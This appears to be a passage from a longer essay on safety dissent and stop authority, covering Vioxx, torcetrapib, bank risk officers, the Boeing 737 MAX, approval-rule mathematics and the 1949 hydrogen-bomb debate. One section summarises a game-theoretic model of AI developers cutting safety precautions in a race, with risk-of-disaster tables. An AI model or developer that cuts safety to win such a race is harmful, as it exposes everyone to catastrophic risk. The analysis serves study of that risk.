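Merck's painkiller Vioxx did have a direct rival, Celebrex, which went on sale in the United States several months before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Vioxx in May 1999. Both drugs were COX-2 inhibitors, which companies developed to relieve pain with less stomach bleeding than older painkillers such as naproxen. Vioxx relieved pain no better than the older drugs, so its main advantage was safety.

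Merck's scientists saw early on that heart attacks could undermine that advantage. The Senate Finance Committee's *FDA, Merck, and Vioxx* (2005), the record of a November 2004 hearing, includes testimony from Gurkipal Singh, a Stanford physician who had read the company's internal documents for the committee. He said that in November 1996, Merck scientists were discussing how older painkillers make platelets less likely to form clots, while Vioxx does not. A trial might then find more heart attacks among patients on Vioxx only because the other drug had prevented some. In emails from early 1997, Merck staff discussed excluding people with weak hearts from the trials. One scientist warned that if the trials excluded aspirin, which also protects the heart, the extra heart attacks might "kill the drug."

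Raymond Gilmartin, Merck's chief executive, replied that in 1996 nobody even had a theory that COX-2 inhibitors could cause heart attacks. Singh agreed that nobody knew this yet. But by April 1998, according to Bruce Psaty, an epidemiologist at the University of Washington, Merck's scientists knew that Vioxx also disabled one of the blood vessels' main defenses against clots, which made harm plausible.

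None of this testimony describes a Merck employee asking the company to hold the drug back. The scientists saw a risk and discussed how to design trials around it, which falls short of internal safety dissent. The clearest dissent in this case came from within the FDA, whose approval Merck needed.

Merck's application for approval covered more than 5,000 patients, and Gilmartin testified that it showed no difference in heart problems between Vioxx and a placebo. But Psaty pointed out that only 752 patients had taken one of the two standard doses for a year or more. By a rough calculation, that was too few to reveal a doubled risk of heart attack. In a later trial, patients on naproxen had about 1.5 heart attacks per 1,000 people per year. At that rate, 752 people would have about one heart attack in a year, or about two if Vioxx doubled the risk.

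The FDA's medical reviewer noticed that in the six-week studies, clotting problems such as heart attacks were more frequent on Vioxx than on a placebo. She wrote that settling the question would take a larger database, but the FDA approved the drug without one.

### After approval

Before Vioxx was approved in May 1999, Merck had to show that it was safe and effective, but after approval, anyone who wanted to restrict it had to show that it was harmful. Graham (2004), who worked in the FDA's Office of Drug Safety, said in *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004* that the FDA treated an approved drug as safe until someone showed with at least 95 percent certainty that it was not. He compared this to refusing to carry an umbrella unless the chance of rain is at least 95 percent.

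The comparison is loose, because a statistical test at the 95 percent level does not give the probability that a drug is harmful. But Graham was right about the asymmetry. A strict test protects patients from useless drugs when a company has to pass it to show that its drug works, but it can keep a harmful drug in use when critics have to pass it to show harm.

Merck started a large trial called VIGOR before the FDA approved Vioxx, and Psaty said its safety results were known by December 1999. He argued that if the FDA had seen them seven months earlier, it might not have approved the drug without further studies.

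### VIGOR and the naproxen explanation

The VIGOR trial randomly assigned about 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis to Vioxx or naproxen, mainly to see which caused fewer stomach problems. Patients took either 50 milligrams of Vioxx a day, twice the usual dose, or a common dose of naproxen. The trial excluded people who were taking aspirin or had recently been diagnosed with heart disease. Psaty estimated that if 1,000 such patients took Vioxx instead of naproxen for a year, they would have 24 fewer stomach and intestinal events, about eight of them serious, but six more heart attacks.

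The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the results in November 2000. Five years later Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005), in *Expression of Concern*, reported that the article had left out three heart attacks, all in patients on Vioxx. The three editors recalculated the risks with and without them:

| Patients and data | Heart attacks on Vioxx | Heart attacks on naproxen | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
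|---|---|---|---|
| All patients, as submitted | 17 | 4 | 4.25 (1.39 to 17.37) |
| All patients, with the missing three | 20 | 4 | 5.00 (1.68 to 20.13) |
| Patients with no medical reason to take aspirin, as submitted | 9 | 4 | 2.25 (0.63 to 10.02) |
| The same patients, with the missing three | 12 | 4 | 3.00 (0.91 to 12.78) |

The overall difference was already large without the three omitted heart attacks. The omission mattered more for the patients who had no medical reason to take aspirin, because it supported the misleading conclusion that only people with existing heart risks were in danger. Curfman and colleagues found that at least two of the article's authors had known about the three heart attacks more than four months before publication. Someone had also deleted other heart data from the manuscript two days before it was submitted. The authors defended the omission by saying that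 the three heart attacks came after the cutoff date for counting such events.

Chance was unlikely to explain 20 heart attacks on Vioxx against 4 on naproxen. But VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not show which drug had caused the difference. If an equally large placebo group would have had 4 heart attacks, Vioxx caused the whole difference. If it would have had 10, Vioxx doubled the number and naproxen cut it by 60 percent. If it would have had 20, Vioxx caused no heart attacks and naproxen prevented 16. Gilmartin said that Merck had left out a placebo because it would have been unethical to leave people in arthritic pain for so long.

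Merck concluded, with some evidence, that naproxen had protected the heart. Naproxen taken twice a day affects platelets much as aspirin does. Merck also checked safety data from two trials in patients with Alzheimer's disease or memory impairment, and found no difference in heart problems between Vioxx and a placebo. But Singh told the Senate Finance Committee that the FDA's reviewers thought naproxen could not account for such a large difference. He also said that in the Alzheimer's data, patients on Vioxx had died at almost twice the rate of those on a placebo. According to Graham, a 2002 study reported that naproxen had no effect on heart attack risk.

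The naproxen explanation was reasonable to propose, and it was also very convenient for Merck. Because Vioxx was already on sale, Merck could keep selling it without proving the explanation, as long as nobody could rule it out.

The FDA did not change the label until April 2002, 22 months after it received the results. Even then, the heart attack information appeared under "Precautions," a less serious heading than "Warnings." Gilmartin attributed the delay to the FDA's requests for more data. Singh blamed a system in which the FDA has to negotiate the wording with the company. Merck kept advertising Vioxx directly to consumers, and sales reached $2.5 billion in 2003.

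### The missing trial and the withdrawal

Singh and Psaty argued that Merck should have run an outcome trial, one large and long enough to count heart attacks reliably. Singh believed that Merck had avoided one for marketing reasons, because merely running it would suggest that the drug might be dangerous. Gilmartin said that Merck had instead planned to analyze heart problems across three large placebo-controlled trials, two of which were already under way. He said Merck had taken outside advice and discussed the plan with the FDA.

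Merck's plan eventually produced an answer, but from a trial with another main purpose. The trial, APPROVe, gave people who had had benign tumors in the large intestine either 25 milligrams of Vioxx a day or a placebo. The risk of a heart attack or stroke was twice as high on Vioxx. An outside board monitoring the trial's safety alerted Merck on September 23, 2004, and Merck withdrew the drug worldwide a week later.

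Gilmartin argued that this record showed a responsible company. Merck had kept studying the drug, announced the VIGOR results within the month it received them, and withdrawn the drug despite believing it could have kept selling it with a new label. His wife took Vioxx until the day Merck withdrew it. He also said that the difference in APPROVe appeared only after 18 months, so a shorter trial would have missed it. Psaty replied that the data were too limited to say with confidence when the risk began.

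Merck withdrew Vioxx quickly once it had the APPROVe result, but that was four and a half years after VIGOR. Graham estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 139,000 additional heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. Gilmartin called such estimates speculation. Graham's range assumes that the risks in VIGOR and APPROVe applied to everyone who took the drug, and his own study of patient records gave a figure of nearly 28,000. Even if the lower figure is right, the delay probably did a great deal of harm.

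That study also led to the clearest case of internal dissent over Vioxx. In August 2004 Graham concluded from it that doctors should stop prescribing the high dose. He testified that FDA managers pressed him to change his conclusions and threatened to keep him from presenting them at a conference. At a meeting on September 22, one manager called the study "a scientific rumor." Merck withdrew Vioxx eight days later, but this doesn't show that Graham's dissent changed the company's decision. Gilmartin said that Graham's study played no part in it, and the timing fits his explanation that APPROVe was the cause.

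It is also hard to say how much the race with Celebrex contributed. Merck was competing hard, and in June 1999 it produced a document about Vioxx titled "In It To Win It." But nobody at the hearing produced evidence that a manager had turned down a heart trial because Celebrex was ahead. The rivalry gave Merck a motive to turn one down, but so did the prospect of billions of dollars in sales.

### What the dissenters lacked

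In both cases, the people who were worried lacked a comparison that would have made their evidence much harder to dismiss. Boisjoly's problem at Thiokol would have been far easier to fix, because he needed the 17 flights without O-ring damage, and those records were already available. The Vioxx comparison required a large, long-term group of patients on a placebo, which nobody could produce quickly.

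They also had no advance threshold, a result written down before testing that obliges the organization to stop or delay. McDonald came closest to having one. He believed that the booster motor was qualified only down to 40°F, and told Mulloy that he could understand a dispute about 53°F but not a launch below 40°F. Mulloy disagreed about what the limit measured, answering that it referred to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. Gene Thomas, the launch director, later testified that a 53°F limit in the written launch rules would have stopped the launch. Hindsight may have made him more certain, but he normally used those rules to decide. With Vioxx, nobody had agreed in advance how many heart attacks would oblige Merck to run a new trial or the FDA to add a warning. The outside board for APPROVe came closer to providing such a threshold, as another would for Pfizer's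 drug torcetrapib in 2006.

The dissenters also had no power to enforce their views. Boisjoly could not keep Lund's first recommendation in force once the managers had changed their minds, and he told the commission that he would never take away management's right to decide. Graham's Office of Drug Safety had no regulatory power, so to get a drug restricted, it had to convince the division that had approved the drug.

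## Formal power to stop

Boisjoly and Graham would have been in a stronger position with stop authority, a formal right to block or halt an action without first persuading the people who want it. An organization can also commit itself by setting an advance threshold.

In the insulin pump case, stop authority would let the tester hold the launch by signing a form, and the head of product would then have to get the hold lifted. An advance threshold might be a line in the test plan: one double dose in 400 trials delays the launch. That rule would rarely stop a good pump. If the true rate of double doses were 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing at least one in 400 trials would be about 4 percent. If the true rate were 1 in 100, the chance would be about 98 percent. The team can work out both numbers before anyone has a bad result to explain away. (Some frontier labs now write thresholds for releasing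 their models.)

A threshold covers only the dangers somebody thought to test for, so a leaking pump would pass this one. A tester with stop authority can respond to the leak but has to decide to do so, perhaps under pressure from the head of product a week before launch. Neither safeguard does much good if the people who want to go ahead can set it aside, as Mulloy did with the launch constraint on the shuttle's O-rings.

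### What a second approval does

If a safety reviewer can stop a plan, the plan needs two approvals instead of one. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1984) models how such rules affect an organization's mistakes when every reviewer sometimes rejects good projects and accepts bad ones. It compares hierarchies, in which a project needs approval at each level, with polyarchies, in which any one of several people can approve it.

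Suppose a reviewer passes a good project with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.3. If two independent reviewers must both approve, the probabilities multiply, so a good project passes with probability 0.64 and a bad one with probability 0.09. If approval from either one is enough, a project fails only when both reject it, so a good one passes with probability 0.96 (1 − 0.2²) and a bad one with probability 0.51 (1 − 0.7²).

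| Approval rule | Good projects that pass | Bad projects that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 80% | 30% |
| Both of two must approve | 64% | 9% |
| Either of two can approve | 96% | 51% |
| Two of three must approve | 90% | 22% |

Requiring a second approval stops most of the bad projects that one reviewer would have let through, but it also stops 16 of every 100 good ones. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how common bad projects are and how much harm they do. If half of all projects are bad, requiring both approvals is better than letting either one suffice as long as a bad project loses at least three-quarters of what a good one gains. If only one project in ten is bad, a bad project has to lose about seven times what a good one gains.

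Sah and Stiglitz thought the conditions that favor polyarchies were the more plausible ones. That seems right for ordinary investments, where a company can usually lose only what it put in. It is much less convincing for an airliner or a heart drug, where one bad approval can kill hundreds of people.

Requiring two approvals out of three rejects fewer good projects and passes fewer bad ones than a single reviewer would, but it takes three reviews and still passes more than a fifth of the bad projects. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, worked out the best committee size and how much agreement to require. A later note, *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, argues that pure hierarchies and pure polyarchies are usually inefficient.

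These figures assume that the reviewers judge independently. If the second reviewer reads only the first one's summary and always agrees with it, the second approval adds nothing, and 30 percent of bad projects pass. If the second reviewer copies the first half the time, about 20 percent pass, more than twice the figure for independent reviewers. The four managers who made Thiokol's final decision on Challenger were all looking at the same seven damaged flights, so their four votes carried little more information than a single vote would have.

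Sharing a boss can compromise reviewers more than sharing information does, because a boss can pressure all of them at once. Suppose a project needs approval from two reviewers who decide independently, and a boss who wants to launch raises each one's chance of passing a bad project from 0.3 to 0.7. Then 49 percent of bad projects get both approvals, whereas a single reviewer under no pressure would have passed 30 percent.

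The boss may also choose the reviewers. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, found that the quality of managers varies more over time when appointments are centralized. If one executive appoints all the safety reviewers, a company is more likely to have several weak ones at once.

Even without any pressure, two reviewers can become less careful because each expects the other to catch mistakes. If each passes half of the bad projects, 25 percent get past both. The company pays for two reviews but gets little more protection than one careful reviewer would provide.

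In a race, a company's veto covers only its own launch. Suppose two rivals are each considering the same bad product, and each requires two independent approvals. If each company has a 9 percent chance of launching it, the chance that at least one does is about 17 percent (1 − 0.91²), nearly double.

### Torcetrapib

In December 2006 an independent board ended development of torcetrapib, the most important drug in Pfizer's pipeline, within days. Pfizer had spent roughly $800 million on the drug as a possible successor to Lipitor, its cholesterol drug. Lipitor was the best-selling medicine in the world, with sales of about $13 billion a year, but would lose its patent protection within about five years. Torcetrapib raises HDL, or "good" cholesterol, by inhibiting a protein called CETP. Other companies were studying similar drugs, but according to MDedge, a medical news service, only torcetrapib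 was in a phase III trial, the last stage before an application for approval.

The trial, ILLUMINATE, enrolled 15,067 patients at high risk of heart disease. According to the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010), 7,533 patients took torcetrapib with atorvastatin, the active ingredient in Lipitor, and 7,534 took atorvastatin with a placebo. Pfizer planned to follow them for an average of four and a half years. The trial was double-blind, so neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was getting torcetrapib, but an independent data safety monitoring board could compare the two groups during the trial.

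Such boards follow stopping rules, set in advance, that specify how uneven the results must be before the board recommends ending a trial. The rule has to be stricter than the usual 1-in-20 standard for statistical significance, because a board that checks the data every few months is more likely to see a false alarm at some point. If the limit for deaths is 1 in 100, for example, the split between the two groups must be so uneven that it would occur by chance less than 1 time in 100 if the drug had no effect and each death were equally likely to fall in either group.

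By the time the ILLUMINATE board acted, 82 patients on torcetrapib had died, compared with 51 in the other group. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance slightly less than 1 time in 100, so under this rule the board would recommend stopping. At 81 deaths to 52, it would have waited. PharmaTimes' *Responsibilities weigh heavily on DSMBs* (2007) reports a *British Medical Journal* editorial on the "narrow line" facing monitoring boards. They may destroy a useful drug because of bad luck if they stop too early, but waiting for certainty leaves patients on a drug that may be killing them.

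Pfizer had given almost no public sign that it was about to stop. Positive results from smaller trials had come out about a month earlier, according to American Medical News (2007). Patient Care reported that an upbeat Pfizer executive told investors the week of the decision that the company was preparing to apply for approval. The board then took its findings to the trial's steering committee, which informed Pfizer. On Saturday, December 2, Pfizer ended the trial and all its other research on torcetrapib. It notified the FDA at 4 p.m. and announced the decision that night. On Monday its shares fell by about a tenth.

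Pfizer's cancellation of torcetrapib is unusually strong evidence that the board changed the company's course. Pfizer had been preparing to seek approval only days earlier, it gave the same reason as the board, and no supplier, budget cut or rival explains the decision. The patients had been in the trial for a median of 550 days, about a third of the planned time. If the gap in deaths had kept growing at the same rate, finishing the trial would have meant about 60 more deaths in the torcetrapib group.

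The board could only recommend stopping the trial, but a recommendation that a company cannot refuse in public works much like a veto. If Pfizer had refused, it would have had to keep giving patients the drug after independent experts had told it that more of them were dying. The steering committee already knew about the recommendation, so Pfizer could not have kept it private. Merck's withdrawal of Vioxx two years earlier had also shown how damaging a delay could be.

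The trial's design also made the result hard to dispute. Both groups in ILLUMINATE took atorvastatin, so it could not explain the difference between them, whereas in VIGOR Merck could say that naproxen had protected the comparison group. *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007) confirmed the increased risk of death and cardiac events, with a final count of 93 deaths on torcetrapib and 59 without it.

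Pfizer's rivals continued developing their own CETP inhibitors. Roche stopped a large trial of dalcetrapib in 2012, and Eli Lilly stopped one of evacetrapib in 2015, both because the drug was not reducing heart problems. Merck tested anacetrapib in about 30,000 patients and reported in 2017 that it cut major coronary events by 9 percent, but decided not to apply for approval. None of these trials found a rise in deaths like torcetrapib's, so the rivals had some reason to think that the danger came from Pfizer's drug rather than the whole class. Pfizer gave up its lead in 2006, when nobody there could have known that none of the three rivals would get a product to market.

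### Risk officers before the financial crisis

Banks make it possible to compare many organizations at once. Large ones employ chief risk officers to watch over the dangers that traders and lenders take on, and the 2008 financial crisis tested all of them at the same time. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 US bank holding companies, which held 78 percent of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They combined six measures into an index of how strong and independent each bank's risk management was:

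- whether the bank had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether they were among the five best-paid executives
- how their pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had banking or finance experience
- whether that committee met more often than average

They also calculated each bank's tail risk, the average loss on its shares during the worst 5 percent of trading days in a year. The average across banks was 4.7 percent. Banks that scored one standard deviation higher on the index had 5.4 percent lower tail risk the following year, which would bring a 4.7 percent loss down to about 4.4 percent. Comparing each bank with itself over time gave a larger effect of 13.2 percent, which would bring the loss down to about 4.1 percent.

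Banks with stronger controls before the crisis also did better during it. A score one standard deviation higher on the index was associated with 10.6 percent lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008, and banks with higher scores had fewer bad loans and higher profits. But Ellul and Yerramilli urged caution about the size of the crisis results, which came from simple comparisons between banks. Banks with strong controls also appeared to hold fewer risky mortgage securities, which seemed to explain the other results, but this difference disappeared once Ellul and Yerramilli allowed more fully for bank size.

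The index is also limited as evidence about dissent, because it uses pay, rank and meetings as signs of influence and does not record whether a risk officer ever blocked a trade. A well-paid risk officer might have had real power, or might simply have worked for a bank that paid well.

In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) examined whether banks' share returns from July 2007 to December 2008 varied with whom the risk officer reported to, allowing for differences such as size and capital. Compared with other banks, those whose risk officer reported directly to the board had returns 24 percentage points higher, and those whose risk officer reported to the chief executive had returns 28 points lower.

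That huge difference fits the idea that a shared boss weakens a reviewer, but it comes from very few banks. Aebi and colleagues studied 372 banks but had information on reporting lines for only 85. Seven risk officers reported to the board and six to the chief executive, so two or three unusual banks could have changed the result a great deal.

The other results suggest that titles and committees mattered less. Having the risk officer on the executive board made no significant difference to returns. Having a risk committee was associated with lower returns, and the committee needed to meet an estimated six or seven times a year to offset this. The average committee met about four times.

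### Strong controls or cautious banks

A cautious bank may take fewer risks and also hire a powerful risk officer, in which case the officer's power might have no effect of its own. Ellul and Yerramilli looked for signs of this in banks' behavior after Russia's 1998 financial crisis. The banks that suffered most had weaker controls than other banks in later years and did not improve them any faster, as would be expected if they had learned from the crisis. This suggests that a bank's attitude to risk is hard to change and shapes both its investments and its controls.

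Ellul and Yerramilli then tried to isolate the effect of the controls. They predicted each bank's controls in later years from the average improvement in controls among other banks of similar size between 1998 and 2000. A bank's own caution is unlikely to have caused its peers to improve, and the predicted controls still went with lower risk, so the controls probably helped reduce risk. The method could still mislead, because banks of similar size may share regulators and lines of business. Ellul and Yerramilli concluded that the controls and a bank's own caution were both important in practice and very difficult to separate. Aebi and colleagues had no comparable method for their data.

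The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 provided a better test. It required publicly traded banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board, and those with at least $50 billion to appoint a chief risk officer. Some banks already had these, while others had to add them. *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) describes a study that compared changes in risk at these two groups, and also compared banks just above the $10 billion line with similar banks just below it.

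The researchers ran 120 versions of the analysis, using five measures of risk. Risk fell significantly in 3 percent of them, rose significantly in 14 percent, and did not change significantly in the other 83 percent. Chance alone would be expected to produce a few significant results in each direction, so these results are not evidence that the requirement made banks safer.

This is more consistent with the earlier findings than it seems. By 2008 every bank in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample had a chief risk officer, so the differences between them during the crisis came from things like pay, rank and the board's attention. A bank can appoint a risk officer to comply with the law and still give that officer very little influence. The most plausible reading is that formal controls help somewhat when a bank means to use them, but do little when it creates them to satisfy a regulator.

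Appointing a risk officer may encourage risk-taking. *The Hazards of Expert Control*, a 2017 study by Dobbin, Kim Pernell and Jiwook Jung, found that banks' holdings of new and complex derivatives rose sharply after many of them appointed chief risk officers. One proposed reason is that the officers sought the best return for a given level of risk, which led them to favor derivatives. In a summary from the American Sociological Association, Pernell adds that other managers may have become less careful once somebody else was in charge of risk. Reviewers who trust each other can relax in the same way, but these managers were also the ones taking the risks.

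### Boeing's authorized representatives

Some Boeing employees had formal authority to review safety on behalf of the government, but that authority did not keep a dangerous design from entering service. Airbus launched the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of its best-selling jet, in December 2010. In July 2011 American Airlines, until then a loyal Boeing customer, agreed to buy 260 Airbus jets. Within weeks Boeing committed to fitting new engines to the 737 instead of designing a new airplane, and called the result the 737 MAX.

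The 737 MAX's new engines were larger and changed how the airplane handled in some situations, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one of the airplane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. False sensor readings triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both airplanes crashed, killing 346 people in total. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff after an 18-month investigation, blamed Boeing's engineering assumptions and management as well as weak oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

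The FAA does not have enough staff to check every part of a new airliner, so it delegates much of the work to the manufacturer's employees, called authorized representatives at Boeing. They check whether designs meet the FAA's requirements and approve them on the agency's behalf. But Boeing pays them and manages their careers, so in the terms of Sah and Stiglitz's model, the second reviewer has the same employer as the first.

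In November 2016, while the 737 MAX was going through certification, Boeing surveyed its authorized representatives. Of those who responded, 39 percent reported potential undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey does not show that pressure changed any particular approval, and people who had experienced pressure may have been more likely to respond. But the right to withhold approval offers limited protection when people who hold it are afraid to report interference.

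Pressure seems to have been only part of the problem, because representatives sometimes failed to use the authority they had. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Authorized representatives knew about this and did not report it to the FAA. In 2013, Boeing staff worried that describing MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification work and pilot training. An authorized representative agreed they could describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system.

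Other Boeing employees asked questions or proposed changes that might have made the MAX safer, but they had no power to insist:

- **A cockpit light.** Boeing considered an indicator light for MCAS and rejected it.
- **A check on the sensors.** Engineers proposed synthetic airspeed, a system already on the 787 that compares data from several sources and can help detect a faulty sensor. One of them, Curtis Ewbank, later filed an internal complaint that managers had turned it down because of its cost and its possible effect on pilot training.
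- **A question about MCAS.** In December 2015, an engineer asked by email whether the failure of a single angle-of-attack sensor could affect the system. Boeing kept the design that relied on one sensor.
- **A production halt.** In June 2018, Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory, urged the head of the 737 program to stop the production line because exhausted workers were making mistakes. The line kept running.

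It is uncertain how much these changes would have helped. Synthetic airspeed might have caught the false readings, but Boeing would still have had to connect it to MCAS. No official investigation traced either crash to the factory problems that worried Pierson. Comparing both sensors before moving the tail would have addressed the failure most directly, and Boeing adopted that design after the crashes.

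Pilot training was central to Boeing's contest with Airbus. Boeing was selling the MAX as an airplane that existing 737 pilots could fly without expensive time in a simulator. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per airplane if the FAA required simulator training. An engineer who proposed a new warning system therefore had to justify both its direct cost and the risk that it would trigger that requirement, while nobody had to show that the airplane was safe without the system.

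Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the FAA's rules. That may be true, but the committee took it as evidence that the rules were flawed. After the crashes, the FAA investigated whether Boeing had put undue pressure on the people inside the company who worked on the agency's behalf. Claims Journal (2020) reports that the agency sent Boeing letters of investigation in June 2019 and March 2020, after the airplane had been grounded.

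Putting all the reviewers on the FAA's payroll would have removed one source of pressure but might not have been enough. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* notes that the FAA sometimes overruled its own technical experts. On the MAX, its specialists wanted better protection for the rudder cables in case an engine broke apart, but FAA managers sided with Boeing.

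## The argument that a rival will do it anyway

Boisjoly, Graham and Boeing's engineers argued about whether a product was safe. But even if dissenters convince a decision-maker that a plan is dangerous, the decision-maker can still go ahead, arguing that a rival will carry it out anyway. That argument combines a prediction about the rival with a judgment about how much falling behind would hurt. Either can be wrong, and each needs its own evidence.

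### When holding back makes sense

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, keeps the two parts separate. Suppose two companies are each considering an insulin pump that lets patients override the limit on their dose, and if one company sells it, the other is sure to follow. The first company needs to estimate three things:

- q, the chance that the rival goes ahead if the company holds back
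- D, the harm that patients escape if neither company goes ahead
- L, the extra loss if only the rival goes ahead, compared with both doing so

If the rival goes ahead with probability q, holding back gains D with probability 1 − q and loses L with probability q. Holding back is the better choice when (1 − q)D is greater than qL, or when q is below D/(D + L). If D is 3 and L is 1, the threshold is 0.75, so the company should hold back even if it thinks the rival has a 70% chance of going ahead. With D still at 3, the threshold falls to 0.25 if L is 9 and rises to about 0.97 if L is 0.1.

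A rival that could build the pump may not want to unless the company does, so its ability to build it is weak evidence about q. But q rises quickly with the number of rivals. If three rivals each have an independent 30 percent chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is about 66 percent (1 − 0.7³).

L depends on how fast the company can catch up. If it would notice the rival's launch and could follow within two months, it risks losing only two months of sales. L can be negative, because holding back may spare the company's own customers some harm whatever the rival does. Pfizer was in roughly that position with torcetrapib, since a competing drug would not have made torcetrapib any less deadly. The argument about rivals is stronger for weapons, because a country that holds back may still be threatened by someone else's.

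### How a race wears down safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models what happens to safety once several teams have entered a race to build AI, though the mathematics applies to any contest with a large prize for finishing first. Each of n teams has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

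Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If one team succeeds, the others get 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 they don't mind who wins, and at e = 1 they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The expected gain and loss balance when s = μ/(en). If that figure is above 1, teams choose complete safety. Adding teams lowers safety because each team is less likely to have won without the extra risk, so it has less to lose by taking it.

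If every team knows the others' capabilities, only the gap between the top two teams matters. At full enmity, a team with a capability lead of 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70 percent risk of disaster.

Suppose that enmity is at its maximum and μ is 2, so that the largest possible difference in skill counts for twice as much as dropping every precaution. The formulas then give these chances of disaster:

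| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Halving the enmity would cut the 42 percent to about 23 percent. More knowledge usually increases the danger, because a team that knows it is weak, or that the race is close, has a reason to take risks. But when skill matters little and enmity is low, making every team's capability public can be safer than letting each team know only its own. More teams can also make the race safer if each knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others. With e at 0.5 and μ at 6, the risk is about 2.1 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five.

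These results depend on the strong assumptions that the winner takes the whole prize, the teams cannot make a binding agreement, none of them can decline to build the AI, and each knows for certain that the others are racing. When American officials had to decide in 1949 whether to race for the hydrogen bomb, they did not know for certain that the Soviet Union was racing.

### The advisory committee's refusal

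In September 1949 the United States detected radioactive debris from the first Soviet atomic test. American scientists had been thinking about a far larger weapon, the hydrogen bomb or "Super," since 1942, but *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) reports that practically no one worked on it between 1947 and 1949. That October Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, called for an effort comparable to the one that had produced the first atomic bomb, and the physicists Edward Teller, Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez campaigned for the same. The commission asked its scientific advisers what to do.

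Eight of the nine advisers met in Washington at the end of October, with Oppenheimer as chair. Their report (General Advisory Committee, 1949) stated that no member was willing to endorse developing the Super with high priority. They gave a concerted effort a better than even chance of producing the bomb within five years. But they wrote that only the difficulty of delivering it would limit its power, and that its use would go much further than the atomic bomb toward exterminating civilians. The absent member, Glenn Seaborg, had written to Oppenheimer that he deplored the prospect of developing it but could not conclude that the country should hold back.

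The eight disagreed on the terms for renouncing the weapon. Six, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wanted an unqualified commitment never to build it. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted the United States to invite other countries to join a pledge. They thought existing instruments would very probably detect a test by anyone who broke it.

In the model's terms, the General Advisory Committee mainly argued that L was small. If the Soviets used a Super, the majority wrote, "reprisals by our large stock of atomic bombs would be comparably effective." Fermi and Rabi also thought the stockpile was adequate for retaliation. The committee wanted to enlarge the stockpile, develop atomic weapons for the battlefield and continue work on boosted bombs, which use a little fusion to make a fission explosion more efficient. If L is close to zero, the threshold for q is close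 to 1, and the United States should hold back even if a Soviet Super is almost certain.

Lee DuBridge, a member of the majority, backed this up with a calculation in December. A Super would release about 1,000 times the energy of an atomic bomb, but the area a bomb destroys grows only with the two-thirds power of its energy, so a Super would destroy only about 100 times the area. He thought 30 atomic bombs would probably do as well as one Super against any realistic target. Each Super would also use up material and reactor time that could have produced eight atomic bombs. After allowing for other costs, he estimated that the Super would destroy only two or three times as much area for the same cost.

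Galison and Bernstein point out some weaknesses in the committee's case. Fermi and Rabi's condition implied that the United States would need the Super if the Soviets built one, but neither they nor the majority explained why it would or would not need one. The committee had also supported slow work on the weapon since early 1947, and did not explain why it now wanted to stop. A sceptical reader could suspect that the members disliked the weapon and then looked for military reasons to oppose it.

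### From the commission to the president

The scientists' objection reached the president this time, unlike the Franck Report and Szilard's petition in 1945. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949), a memorandum of November 9, gave Truman the advisers' views and enclosed their report. The commissioners had split 3 to 2. Chairman David Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth recommended against developing the bomb at that time. Gordon Dean and Strauss wanted to approach the Soviets secretly about controlling such weapons, and to develop the bomb if that failed and the military agreed.

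Smyth, a physicist, added that a decision against the bomb would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed. In a written exchange at about this time, Strauss asked him whether the Soviets could build a Super and whether they might try, and Smyth answered yes to both. Strauss then asked whether the United States could safely do without one, and Smyth wrote, "I don't know." Smyth had conceded that q might be high, but Strauss still had to show that L was large.

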